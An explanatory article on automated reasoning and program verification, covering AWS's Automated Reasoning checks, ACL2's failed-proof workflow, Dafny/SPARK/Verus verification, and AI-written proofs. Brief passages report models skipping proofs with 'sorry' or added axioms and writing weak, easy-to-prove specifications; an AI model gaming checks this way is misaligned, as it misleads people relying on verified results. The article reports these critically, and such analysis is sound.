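An answer with several claims can get several verdicts, and the service reports the worst as the overall result. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than a contradiction. None of the verdicts blocks an answer, so the company's own software has to decide whether to send it, have the chatbot rewrite it or ask the user a question.

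For an ambiguous translation, the reviewer sees up to two competing readings and situations in which they lead to different results. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* describes the usual causes. If one reading turns "2 years" into `tenureMonths = 24` and the other into `tenureMonths = 2`, the variable's description should say that it is measured in months and that years must be converted. If one reading uses `tenureMonths` and the other `monthsOfService`, the rules have two variables for the same idea, and the reviewer should merge them. If the question is "Can they take leave?", no change to the rules will reveal who "they" are, so the software should ask. Lowering the required level of agreement would also remove the warning, but AWS calls this a last resort.

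The three models can agree on a wrong translation. If they all turn "2 years" into 2 months, the confidence score is a perfect 1.0 and the reviewer gets no warning. An and colleagues also describe this voting only for answers, while the translation of the policy itself relies on optional human review.

### Eighteen months of service

Suppose the handbook gives parental leave to full-time employees with at least 12 months of service. A full-time employee with 18 months of service asks whether she can take it, and the chatbot says yes. The service translates this exchange into the premises `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18` and the claim `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The rule shown above applies because 18 is more than 12, so the service returns VALID and cites that rule.

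Now suppose the language model had misread 12 as 24 and extracted these rules instead:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (>= tenureMonths 24))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)

(=> (< tenureMonths 24)
    (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

The service now returns INVALID for the same correct answer. The reviewer, who had marked this test as VALID, checks the translation first and finds it correct, so the fault must be in the rules. The service cites the second rule, and the reviewer follows its link to the handbook, which has 12 where the rule has 24. The reviewer needs to correct both rules, because correcting only the cited one changes the verdict to SATISFIABLE, as the rules would then neither forbid nor grant leave after 18 months.

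The pair also exposes a gap in the single rule at the start, which grants leave to some people but leaves everyone else's eligibility open. If the chatbot tells an employee with three months of service that she is eligible, the verdict is only SATISFIABLE. Most readers would take the handbook's sentence to exclude her, but neither the sentence nor a literal translation of it does. The generated situations help a reviewer catch this. AWS's example is a full-time employee with three months of service who is eligible for leave. The reviewer rejects it, and the service proposes a rule to exclude it.

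Mistakes of this sort are easy to make even in one-line rules, and AWS's troubleshooting guide contains two. In the first, the source document requires "12+ months", but the corrected rule contains `(> tenureMonths 12)`, which excludes an employee with exactly 12. A test using 18 months would not catch the error. The second involves a policy that wrongly grants leave to all full-time employees. The guide suggests adding a rule that denies leave to those with 12 months or less, but unless the reviewer also changes the old rule, a new full-time employee is both eligible and not eligible, and questions about her return IMPOSSIBLE. Later, the guide gives almost the same pair of rules as an example of a conflict.

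### What the 99% measures

At the launch AWS advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". An and colleagues also report a figure above 99%, but for what they call soundness rather than ordinary accuracy. They define soundness as one minus the share of *all* decisions in which the service wrongly returned VALID. (Elsewhere soundness is a property that a checker either has or lacks.) A service that never returned VALID would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall, the share of correct answers that the service approves.

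Their test used 563 questions and answers about 59 documents, each run three times, with rules that nobody had reviewed. They generated most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing the claim. The table compares the service with some of the alternatives they tried.

| Method | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
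|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations agreeing | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all agreeing | 366 | 30 | 98.2% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 976 | 118 | 93.0% |

The service approved 15% of the correct answers and correctly judged whether an answer was valid in 42% of cases. Rejecting everything would have been right in 33%. The solver's advantage on this test was modest. When the service returned VALID, it was wrong about once in 18 times, compared with about once in 13 for the three judges without a solver. The judges also approved more than twice as many correct answers.

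An and colleagues consider the low recall acceptable. A bank that wrongly promises a customer an interest-free loan has a serious problem, while an answer that fails the check can go to a member of staff or back to the chatbot for revision. This policy is reasonable if staff can handle the volume, which revision reduces somewhat. On policies from six businesses, the share of answers judged VALID rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision, but the service itself did the judging. When the three language models judged revised answers from the main test, the service's soundness was 89.9%. Those models make mistakes too, so the true figure is uncertain, but a chatbot that keeps rewriting until the checker accepts will sometimes stop at an answer the checker has wrongly accepted.

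Human review helped in the one case studied, Ryanair's refund policy. Several hours of work raised recall from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. But the test had only 18 wrong answers, and a checker that approves one wrong answer in ten would have a 15% chance of approving none of them. The people revising the rules also had access to about two thirds of the tests.

All these figures come from Amazon. There appears to be no published independent test of the service, and outsiders cannot repeat Amazon's own test because its version of the questions is not public.

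### An exact solver between two translations

AWS's documentation calls the solver's step mathematically sound but warns that the translation before it "may contain errors". The solver can still be useful. An and colleagues invented a park whose admission price depends on season, age, discounts and credits that visitors can buy cheaply. Two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, accepted the answer that a senior citizen with $35.40 could not get in during the low season. The solver found that the visitor could get in by buying 15 credits for $9 and paying $35.34 in all, including tax.

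But that result depends on how one reads the policy's 10% tax on "the final expense". Amazon's rules apply the tax to what the visitor actually spends. If it applies to the full admission fee instead, the same purchase costs $35.94, which is too much. The visitor could then get in only by buying 20 credits and using 19, and the policy doesn't make clear whether that is allowed. The solver calculates correctly on any of these readings but can't determine which one is right.

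Real policies have the same gaps. An and colleagues quote a Ryanair policy that offers a possible refund if a flight is at least five hours late but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the flight anyway can claim. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a language model may silently adopt one reading of an ambiguous requirement. For *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which translates English requirements into a logic for sequences of events, researchers discarded 48% of the existing test examples after finding ambiguities and inconsistencies. Mathematicians face a similar problem when a formal statement doesn't match the theorem they had in mind.

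The translation can also leave out relevant details. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who plans to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the verdict may be VALID. The service will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, so a reviewer who looks only at the verdict would miss it.

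In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a separate service that checks the actions of AI agents instead of a chatbot's answers. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, said that mathematical logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". An agent's request to use a tool is already structured data, so Greenlight may need less translation when it runs. However, a language model still drafts its rules from company documents. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) reports that teams approve the rules before they take effect and can first see which of the agent's past actions a proposed rule would have blocked.

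## Reading a failed proof: the ACL2 prover

ACL2 ("A Computational Logic for Applicative Common Lisp") proves theorems about programs written in a version of Lisp. Engineers use it to verify processors and software that they have modelled as such programs. Its users usually work from a failed proof, rather than from a verdict and the rules behind it, as a reviewer of an Amazon policy does. When a proof attempt fails, ACL2 prints formulas it could not simplify, and the user can often tell from them what the prover lacks.

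Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore began work on ACL2's ancestor in Edinburgh in 1971, aiming for a fully automatic prover. This work led to Nqthm, which Warren Hunt used in 1985 to verify the design of the FM8501 microprocessor. ACL2 is Nqthm's successor, and its main developers, Moore and Matt Kaufmann, no longer expect it to work without human help. ACL2's manual, *How the theorem prover works*, compares the prover to a partner that supplies accuracy and perseverance while the user supplies "quirky, error-prone, creative insight".

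### Rewriting, then induction

ACL2 first tries to simplify a goal by splitting it into cases and applying rewrite rules, most of which come from definitions and from theorems it has already proved. A rewrite rule made from an equation replaces anything that matches the left side with the corresponding right side. Two rules that undo each other can put the prover in an endless loop.

When simplification has no more effect, ACL2 tries some riskier steps, such as replacing a complicated term with a new variable, and then tries induction. For a claim about lists, induction usually means proving it for the empty list, then proving it for a non-empty list, assuming it holds for that list without its first element. ACL2 bases the form of induction on the recursive functions in the goal, so if a function works through a list one element at a time, ACL2 may try a proof that does the same.

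The user gives no commands during this process. They can attach hints beforehand, but mostly they guide ACL2 by having it prove lemmas, which are theorems that help prove other theorems. ACL2 then stores each lemma as a rule. This is safer than adding a statement to SUMO, because ACL2 must prove the lemma before using it. A badly chosen lemma can still send later proofs in the wrong direction, but it cannot make a false theorem provable. ACL2 also checks that a recursive function always terminates before accepting its definition. Otherwise a user could define f(x) as f(x) + 1 and derive a contradiction.

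### The Method

ACL2's developers teach a procedure they call The Method. The user submits a theorem, and the first proof attempt typically fails. The user then looks at the "key checkpoints" that ACL2 prints at the end, which are formulas at which ordinary simplification stopped. The user thinks of a fact that would help with a checkpoint, states it as a lemma and submits it to ACL2. If that proof fails too, the user applies the same procedure to the lemma. Once ACL2 proves the lemma, the user returns to the original theorem.

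ACL2's *What questions to ask at key checkpoints* recommends picking one checkpoint, perhaps the simplest, and first asking whether it is true. If it isn't, the original theorem probably needs changing. If it is, the user looks for a simpler fact about a few of the functions in it. ACL2 may already have that fact as a rule but be unable to use it, because the rule is switched off, its left side doesn't match, or one of its conditions can't be established. The user should consider induction only when no simplification is available, and may have to generalize the formula first. The manual also recommends rerunning the whole proof after any repair, because the new rule may change the other checkpoints.

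ACL2's *The Method* says that no procedure followed by rote will lead to difficult proofs, and that the capital letters in its name are a reminder of how pretentious such advice is.

### Reversing a list twice

A standard exercise is to prove that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. Pucella (2009), in *More Proof Examples in the ACL2 Theorem Prover*, works through it for students. In the formulas below, `nil` is the empty list, `(car x)` is the first element of x, and `(cdr x)` is the rest. `(list a)` is a list containing only a, `(cons a x)` puts a in front of x, and `(app x y)` joins two lists. The function `rev` reverses the rest of the list and then attaches the first element at the end:

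```
(defun rev (x)
  (if (endp x)
      nil
      (app (rev (cdr x)) (list (car x)))))
```

Pucella first asks ACL2 to prove `(= (rev (rev x)) x)`. The attempt fails, and one of the key checkpoints is:

```
(implies (not (consp x)) (not x))
```

In Lisp, this means that anything without a first element is the empty list. The formula is false because the number 5 has no first element but is not the empty list. The theorem was also false as stated, because ACL2 functions accept any input and reversing 5 twice gives `nil`, not 5. Pucella adds the condition `(true-listp x)`, which requires x to be a proper list ending in `nil`.

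ACL2 now disposes of the empty list but gets stuck on longer ones. Call the first element x1 and the rest x2. ACL2 can assume that x2 is a proper list and that reversing x2 twice restores it, which is the induction hypothesis. The checkpoint asks it to prove from this that:

```
(equal (rev (app (rev x2) (list x1)))
       (cons x1 x2))
```

ACL2 cannot apply the induction hypothesis because this formula reverses two *joined* lists, and ACL2 has no rule for that. The missing fact is that reversing a joined list is the same as reversing both parts and joining them in the opposite order:

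```
(equal (rev (app x y))
       (app (rev y) (rev x)))
```

In Pucella's session, ACL2 gets past this checkpoint without help. It replaces `(rev x2)` with a new variable, which produces a special case of the missing lemma, and proves that case by a second induction. Pucella calls this lucky and tells his students not to rely on it. He writes that when ACL2 has to generalize, the user has usually failed to identify a reusable lemma.

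The same kind of guess fails when ACL2 tries to prove the lemma itself. If x is empty, ACL2 still has to prove that `(rev y)` equals `(app (rev y) nil)`, which is true because attaching an empty list changes nothing. ACL2 then replaces `(rev y)` with a variable that can stand for anything, including 5. Joining 5 to the empty list gives `nil`, so the new formula is false and the rest of the attempt is wasted. Someone who read only the last formula in the trace might conclude that the lemma was false, so the formula to read is the earlier one, where simplification stopped.

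In a 2007 session on the ACL2 website, the user responds to the same failure by proving that appending an empty list to any proper list leaves it unchanged, then tries the lemma again. The proof fails at the same formula. The new rule applies only to proper lists, and ACL2 has no rule establishing that `rev` always returns one. The trace looks the same whether a rule is missing or can't be applied, so the user has to work out which is the case. Once ACL2 has proved that `(rev x)` is always a proper list, the third attempt succeeds.

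With the lemma about joined lists in place, Pucella's proof needs only one induction. For a non-empty list, the rewriting goes essentially like this:

| Term | Reason |
|---|---|
| `(rev (rev x))` | starting point |
| `(rev (app (rev (cdr x)) (list (car x))))` | definition of `rev` |
| `(app (rev (list (car x))) (rev (rev (cdr x))))` | **the new lemma** |
| `(app (list (car x)) (rev (rev (cdr x))))` | a one-element list is its own reverse |
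| `(app (list (car x)) (cdr x))` | induction hypothesis |
| `x` | the first element followed by the rest is the whole list |

As with Ada's family, a person had to work out which checkpoint was false and required another condition, and which was true and required another rule.

### From the AMD K5 to a model that boots Linux

In 1994, Intel's Pentium processor turned out to divide some numbers incorrectly. The following year, Moore, Kaufmann and Tom Lynch of AMD used ACL2 to prove that the core of the division algorithm in a competing processor, the AMD K5, was correct. David Russinoff then worked on multiplication, division and square roots for the K7, a later AMD processor sold as the Athlon. Verifying the Athlon's floating-point circuits revealed design errors that extensive testing had missed. Arithmetic suits this approach because there are far too many pairs of inputs to test, and the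 floating-point standard defines exactly what the result should be.

Other chip designers followed. *Proceedings of the Thirteenth International Workshop on the ACL2 Theorem Prover* (Kaufmann and Rager, 2015) includes a report on Oracle's verification of floating-point and integer arithmetic. In 2022, Russinoff and five colleagues published a proof for a circuit that multiplies and then adds, combining ACL2 with a program that checks whether two designs are equivalent. *On Automating Proofs of Multiplier Adder Trees using the RTL Books* (2025) is about automating more of the work on multipliers.

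ACL2 users also model whole processors to prove properties of the programs that run on them. Such a proof is only as reliable as the model, but an ACL2 model is a program, so people can run it and compare its behaviour with a real chip's. According to a talk at the ACL2 Workshop (2023), developers spent six months extending and correcting a model of the x86 processors used in most PCs until it could boot Linux and run ordinary programs, though it still had no network support. *RV32I in ACL2* (2025) models the basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design.

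Much of this work goes into a shared library. *Proof Robustness in ACL2* (Smith, 2021) counted more than 170,000 theorems in it. Additions reported at the 2023 ACL2 Workshop covered cryptography, blockchains and programming languages as well as hardware.

Anyone who relies on ACL2 theorems has to trust more of the software than they would with a prover built on a small kernel. An introduction to ACL2 explains that the system does not produce a formal proof, though its developers believe one exists whenever ACL2 accepts a theorem. Other users can replay the lemmas in ACL2, but the same prover could repeat the same mistake.

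### What the user has to learn

Unlike users of solvers that return only "unknown" or run out of time, ACL2 users can see from the trace where the reasoning stopped and work on that point. But a checkpoint only helps someone who knows what ACL2 would normally have done next. To diagnose the second failure in the 2007 session, for instance, the user had to know that ACL2 doesn't apply a stored rule if it can't establish the rule's condition.

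ACL2's tutorial takes several hours, perhaps days, and warns that people who start before they know how to use the prover will only be frustrated. Experienced users still run into failed proofs. In *Advances in ACL2 Proof Debugging Tools*, Kaufmann and Moore (2023) write that a user's experience generally includes many failed attempts, and they were still improving the tools that show what the rewriter did with a particular rule.

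If rules undo each other or the number of cases explodes, ACL2 can run for a long time without printing anything, and the user has to interrupt it. In other cases, its whole approach to the theorem is wrong. According to the manual, users will notice this because the checkpoints raise issues that seem irrelevant. Users then have to plan the proof themselves and give ACL2 the main lemmas in order. This takes mathematical skill as well as familiarity with the software. *PEARLS*, from the US defence research agency DARPA, lists the highly specialized skills that verification requires as one of the obstacles to its wider use.

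### Proof critics

Researchers have tried to automate the diagnosis since well before the current interest in machine learning. In proof planning, a program follows a strategy that sets out the expected pattern of a proof. When an attempt departs from that pattern, a routine called a proof critic tries to repair it, for example by proposing a lemma or a different induction.

In *Interactive Proof Critics*, Ireland, Jackson and Reid (1999) developed and evaluated an interface that lets the user and an inductive prover analyse a failed proof together. They drew on research in human-computer interaction as well as theorem proving. They wanted to keep the automatic repairs but let a person help choose them.

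*Proof-Directed Debugging and Repair*, by Dennis, Monroy and Nogueira, applies the same approach to faulty programs. A student had written a function, `removeAll`, to delete every copy of a number from a list. Given the number 1 and the list 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 1, it returned 2, 3, 4, 1, which is wrong but doesn't make the cause obvious. Dennis and colleagues tried to prove in Isabelle that the number never appears in the result. The proof succeeded for an empty list and for a list starting with the number to be deleted. For a list starting with anything else, it stopped at a goal about `removeOne`, a function from an earlier exercise, although the induction hypothesis was about `removeAll`. The student had copied the old function and forgotten to change one of the calls.

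Here the failed proof was more informative than the failed test because its branches matched the program's. But a person still had to recognize that this goal was a real dead end and not the result of a bad step earlier in the proof. Their prototype for automatic repair could fill in a case that a student had left out but could not yet replace a wrong call like this one. They also assumed that a tutor or another expert had supplied a correct specification.

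### Kestrel's repair tools

The Kestrel Institute, a research organization in California, later used machine learning to suggest repairs for ACL2. In *Using Counterexample Generation and Theory Exploration to Suggest Missing Hypotheses*, Gamboa, Manolios and colleagues (2023) describe creating the training data by taking theorems from the shared library and removing a hint, a condition or a supporting library. They had ACL2 try to prove each altered theorem, then trained models to predict from the resulting checkpoints what was missing.

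On *Proof Repairer*, Kestrel Institute's web page for the tool, the user pastes in a theorem and its checkpoints and receives suggestions ranked by confidence. The 12 kinds of suggestion include using a lemma, loading a library, switching a rule on or off and adding a condition. One weakness of the training method is that every broken theorem had a known repair, whereas a user's theorem may be false in a way that no small change will fix, or may need a lemma that nobody has written.

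Gamboa and colleagues report that simple fixed suggestions, such as switching on all definitions, sometimes worked well enough without machine learning. They also found that suggesting a new condition is riskier than suggesting a hint, because a condition changes what the theorem means. A theorem that already requires x ≥ 0 may become easy to prove if the tool adds x ≤ 0, but it then covers only x = 0. Checking whether ACL2 accepts the repaired theorem would not reveal that it had been narrowed.

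They therefore built a separate tool, DrLA, that suggests missing conditions without machine learning. It collects values for which the theorem holds and values for which it fails, then looks for a condition that separates the two groups. If several conditions work, it chooses the most general one. For ACL2's built-in `reverse` function, DrLA suggested that x should be a list or a string. Gamboa and colleagues had expected only lists, but the suggestion was correct because `reverse`, unlike Pucella's `rev`, can also reverse strings.

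DrLA did much worse on a theorem about looking up an element's position in a list and then fetching the element at that position. This returns the original element only if it was in the list. DrLA missed that condition because the function `member`, which tests for it, appeared neither in the theorem nor in the definitions behind it. When the researchers supplied `member`, DrLA made 11 suggestions, such as "k is in x, or x is a negative rational number". DrLA favors more general conditions, and none of its examples happened to rule out the alternatives, so it discarded the right one. Only two of the suggestions were enough to prove the theorem, and both applied just to the empty list. Gamboa and colleagues add that a user who knows to supply `member` could write the condition without DrLA.

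### Machine-made lemmas

Proposing lemmas is less risky, because the prover can reject a false one without any change to the theorem. *Proof-Pattern Recognition and Lemma Discovery in ACL2* (2013) describes a tool that groups similar theorems and adapts the lemmas used to prove one to suit another. In a test with 996 theorems, 37% of the groups were suitable for adapting lemmas, though that figure doesn't measure how many of the new lemmas helped to complete a proof.

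Language models can propose lemmas without a similar theorem to copy from. *Large Lemma Miners* (2025) combines language models with formal checking to produce induction proofs for hardware, but calls the result "only a first step" and leaves larger designs and industrial tests for future work. *CircuitProver* (2026), which uses AI agents to write hardware proofs in Lean, still lists finding lemmas among the tasks that take substantial human effort.

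## When the solver gives no reason: SPARK, Dafny and other program verifiers

ACL2 prints the formulas at which a proof stopped, but the program verifiers SPARK, Dafny and Verus rely on SMT solvers, which often return only "unknown" or run out of time. SPARK checks critical software written in Ada, Verus checks programs written in Rust, and Dafny is a programming language with its own verifier. All three aim to show, without running a program, that it meets its specification for every possible input.

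The programmer writes the specification next to the code, as a contract. A precondition must be true when a procedure starts, and a postcondition must be true when it finishes. The verifier turns the code and the contract into verification conditions, formulas that together imply the procedure meets its contract. It then sends them to the solver.

### A loop that doubles a number

This Dafny method doubles a number by repeatedly adding 2:

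```
method Double(n: int) returns (d: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures d == 2 * n
{
  var i := 0;
  d := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant d == 2 * i
  {
    i := i + 1;
    d := d + 2;
  }
}
```

The line that starts with `invariant` gives a loop invariant, a fact that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. The verifier needs one because n can be any size, so it can't work through the passes one at a time. It checks a single arbitrary pass instead, and the invariant is all it knows about the earlier ones. This gives three conditions:

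| When | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| before the loop | if n ≥ 0, then 0 = 2 × 0 | proved |
| after each pass | if d = 2i and i < n, then d + 2 = 2(i + 1) | proved |
| at the end | if d = 2i and i ≥ n, then d = 2n | **not proved** |

For the last condition, the solver can return the counterexample n = 3, i = 5 and d = 10. Here d is twice i and i is at least n, but d is not twice n.

The program is still correct. The loop raises i by one each time and stops at 3, so i never reaches 5. The invariant is true but too weak, because it allows i to exceed n. The programmer adds a second invariant, `invariant i <= n`. It holds at the start because n is not negative, and it holds after each pass because a pass begins only if i is less than n. When the loop ends, i is at most n and at least n, so it equals n, and d is 2n.

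### Bug, wrong specification or missing hint

A user who gets a counterexample can run the program on the same input. With n = 3, the method correctly returns 6, so the problem is in the annotations.

If the programmer had written `while i <= n` instead, the solver could return n = 3, i = 4 and d = 8 with the original invariant. This time the code would have a bug, because the method really would return 8. If the loop is right but the precondition is missing, the invariant `i <= n` fails before the first pass when n is −1. The method returns 0 for that input, but the postcondition requires −2. Someone who knows what the method is for has to decide whether the code should handle negative numbers or callers should never pass one. If they restore the precondition, the verifier will check that every call passes a non-negative number.

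Dailler, Marché and Moy write in *Lightweight Interactive Proving inside an Automatic Program Verifier* that counterexamples help with trivial mistakes but may be spurious or absent in complex cases. They add that there is no easy way to tell a true bug from an incomplete specification.

One of their examples has neither fault. A function takes an array a of at least 1,000 numbers and a number x from 0 to 10, and returns the position (2x + 1)². The precondition guarantees that there are no negative numbers at positions of the form 4i + 1 (1, 5, 9 and so on). The postcondition requires that the number at the returned position is not negative either. This follows because

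$$(2x+1)^2 = 4(x^2+x)+1$$

and the precondition therefore applies with i = x² + x. The solvers Alt-Ergo, CVC4 and Z3 all failed to prove it. When the user typed `instantiate H x*x+x`, where H is the label of the rule about the array, Alt-Ergo completed the proof.

### Choosing instances of a rule

SMT solvers work best on formulas about particular numbers and array elements. A rule that begins "for all i" covers infinitely many cases, so the solver has to choose which ones to use, a step called quantifier instantiation. In program verification, solvers usually choose using patterns, also called triggers. If a rule has the pattern a[i] and the problem contains a[7], the solver adds the rule's instance for i = 7.

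Patterns depend on how an expression is written, which is probably why the three solvers failed above. The square in the goal doesn't look like 4i + 1, although they are equal for the right i. Verus lets programmers mark the pattern themselves. In *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) stores a set of small numbers as bits and needs a rule that all unused bits are zero. He marks the expression that tests a bit as the pattern, so the solver considers the rule for the bits that the program tests.

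A badly chosen pattern can make the solver add instances of a rule endlessly, which is called a matching loop. To state that an array is sorted, a programmer might write that a[i] ≤ a[i+1] for all i, with the pattern a[i]. If the program contains a[0], the solver adds a[0] ≤ a[1]. This contains a[1], so the solver adds a[1] ≤ a[2], and so on. Programmers usually fix this by rewriting the rule. "For all i ≤ j, a[i] ≤ a[j]" is equivalent, and if its pattern requires both a[i] and a[j], its instances contain only elements already in the problem.

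Solvers also limit how deep such chains can go. *A Deeper Look at Depth* (2026) explains that a solver returns "unknown" with too few instances and runs out of time with too many. The paper also shows that some leading solvers measure depth in a way that can give different results for logically equivalent problems. On a set of queries known to be unstable, a more consistent measure reduced the number of proofs lost to harmless changes by 94%.

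### Proofs that break after a harmless edit

*Sundance* (2026) notes that renaming a variable can make a proof fail. The condition still means the same thing, but the solver may make its choices in a different order and never reach the useful instance. A programmer who sees a failure right after an edit can't tell whether the edit introduced a bug or only changed the solver's search.

Researchers measure this instability by making changes that should not affect the result. *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization* (2024) describes earlier tests in which researchers took queries from Dafny and from F*, another language for verified programs, then renamed symbols, reordered statements and changed the solvers' random seeds. They found that both Z3 and cvc5 were unstable.

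In *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026) ran the same two solvers on 60,000 reordered queries, with a limit of 20 minutes each. They called a query unstable if the standard deviation of its running times was at least as large as their average. If some versions timed out, they called the query unstable if the solver finished clearly more than 5% but clearly fewer than 95% of the versions. The table shows the share of unstable queries. "Hard" queries are those that had timed out on at least one solver.

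| Source of queries | Z3, random | Z3, hard | cvc5, random | cvc5, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 8% | 29% | 6% | 9% |
| Symbolic execution | 0% | 1% | 9% | 7% |
| Solver competition | 5% | 14% | 6% | 12% |

The queries in the first two rows came from tools that search a program for errors by bounded model checking or symbolic execution, not from SPARK, Dafny or Verus, so the rates for those verifiers may differ. Evans and colleagues also changed only the order of the statements. Even a low rate is a nuisance in a large project, because if 1% of 5,000 conditions are unstable, 50 may fail after an unrelated edit. The effect on solving time can also be extreme. Some queries took almost no time in a favourable order, including one that took nearly 16 minutes in its original order.

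Instability wastes time but does not make false results provable. If a sound solver proves any one version of a condition, the condition is true, so it is legitimate to try again with a different order or seed. But retrying may not help next time, so users also need to find the cause. Evans and colleagues describe Shake, which removes probably irrelevant statements before the solver starts, and Cazamariposas, which identifies the statements likely to be causing the instability and suggests repairs. *Sundance* reviews both kinds of remedy, among others, and judges that none fully solves the problem.

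### Steering a failed condition in SPARK

When no solver could prove a condition, SPARK users could once, as a last resort, open it in a separate proof assistant such as Coq (now Rocq). But they then had to learn a new language and had no easy way to hand the remaining steps back to the automatic provers. Dailler and colleagues added commands to the SPARK editor for examining a condition and supplying the missing step.

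They demonstrate these on a function that looks for a short list inside a longer one. It returns the position of a match, or 0 if there is none. The function tries each position in turn, and the loop invariant is that none of the positions tried so far matches. SPARK proved the invariant and showed that the function never reads outside an array, but it could not prove the postcondition.

The missing argument is a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the loop ends without a match, although the short list occurs in the longer one at some position k. The loop has tried every position, so by the invariant there is no match at k. The solvers failed to apply the invariant to k, but the user can do this with six commands. Two bring in the definition of "occurs in" and three take it apart to obtain k. The last, `instantiate H18 k`, applies the invariant to that position. The solvers then finish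 this half of the proof, and the other half is similar.

For one challenge from a 2012 verification competition, Dailler and colleagues replaced all three Coq proofs with a few commands of this kind. They had not yet studied how well ordinary users cope with the commands. The conditions are much longer than the Ada code would suggest, because SPARK first translates the code into another language. The editor does restore the programmer's names. Labels such as H18 can change when somebody adds an annotation, and saved commands may then stop working. Users must also trust the commands, since a faulty one could replace a false condition with a true one. Dailler and colleagues regard verifying the commands as a longer-term task.

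### Verification conditions as Lean theorems

A verifier built inside a proof assistant doesn't need a separate set of commands. Gladshtein, Kurin and colleagues criticize SMT-based verifiers for requiring extra annotations and giving little help when a proof fails. Their verifier, Velvet, is a Lean library that tries an SMT solver first and lets the user finish the proof in Lean.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) applies Velvet to a method that decides whether a number is *not* prime. Velvet generates 15 verification conditions, each an ordinary Lean theorem. Automatic tools prove 14 of them, and the user can prove the last by hand or give it to an AI prover such as Aristotle. Lean has also checked a proof that the conditions imply that the program is correct, an assurance most verifiers lack. Gladshtein and Leino, in *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition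 Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, stress that a verifier's output can be trusted only if the conditions it generates are sound. If the verifier omits a necessary condition, a faulty program can pass even when the solver makes no mistakes.

According to its guide, Verus is designed to keep its conditions small and simple enough for a solver like Z3. Vermilion, an experimental add-on, turns these conditions into readable Lean theorems, so users can see exactly what remains to be proved, much as ACL2 users can. Ilya Sergey, who also worked on Velvet, announced Vermilion in September 2026 as "a two-weekend fun project". Users can try to prove a theorem by hand or with an SMT solver, Lean's own automation, results from the mathematical library Mathlib or an AI system. If none of these methods works, they still have to work out for themselves whether the theorem is false or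 just hard to prove.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can propose loop invariants as safely as they can propose lemmas for ACL2, because the verifier rejects false ones. *AutoVerus* (2024) reports correct proofs for more than 90% of 150 small Verus tasks. *VeruSAGE* uses 849 harder proof tasks from eight verified Rust systems, and the best combination of 2025 model and tools completed over 80% of them.

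In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models received only a formal specification and had to write both the code and the proof. They succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The problem sets differed, so the gaps don't show how much harder one language is than another. Newer models would probably score higher in all three.

Verification languages have ways to skip a proof, and a model can use them. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and an added axiom can assume the statement that was to be proved. The instructions in *A benchmark for vericoding* allow a model to use `sorry` while it works but require the final version to contain no such bypasses. A program can check for them, so a human reviewer need not.

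In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) wrote that a specialist still had to guide the process, but he expected full automation within a few years. A year later, Crichton wrote most of the specifications for his verified set by hand and relied heavily on AI for the proofs.

### Lean Squad and specifications written by AI

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a workflow in which AI agents write the specifications as well as the proofs. The agents study a codebase, decide what it ought to do, write that down formally and prove theorems about it in Lean, with "near-zero human involvement". On three real codebases, they produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems and found real bugs in a drone autopilot's software.

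The bugs are better evidence than the number of theorems, because engineers can confirm a bug without trusting the specification that led to it. That number is a poor measure of how reliable the rest of the code is. The drone autopilot isn't written in Lean, so the theorems are about a Lean version of its code and apply to the drone only if the two versions behave alike. The 1,200 theorems could also all be true without covering the property that matters.

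Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues (2026) call the danger "vibe verification" in *PDD Kit*. They write that models that write their own specifications tend to choose statements that are easy to prove but rule out almost nothing. The SPARK function that looks for one list inside another shows how a specification can be too weak. Dailler and colleagues deliberately simplified its postcondition, which requires only *some* positive result within the longer list when there is a match. A function that returned 1 for every match would satisfy it. The blog Proofs and Intuitions (2026) reports that automated testing found that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code were too weak.

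PDD Kit, a prototype from GitHub and Microsoft, lets people decide what the program should do. The team answers a series of questions, and the system records their decisions in plain language, such as that only admin accounts get admin tokens. Two reviewers must approve this record. The system then translates what it can into a specification for Verus, which checks the code, and uses tests for the rest. Lavaee and colleagues promise that users need no background in formal methods. But a reviewer without that background can approve the English sentence and still miss a mistake in its translation, as with Amazon's policy rules.

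In larger projects, people inspect a smaller fraction of the work. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes a 2026 project in which AI agents wrote millions of lines of Lean about the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review. This saves a great deal of work if the agents flag the right 1%, but a misunderstanding by the agents that also appears in the specification could be anywhere in the other 99%.

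According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security. The article also quotes Will Wilson, a sceptic who has an interest in the matter because he heads the software-testing company Antithesis. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found more faults in the verified code.

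## Calling automated provers from a proof assistant: Isabelle's Sledgehammer

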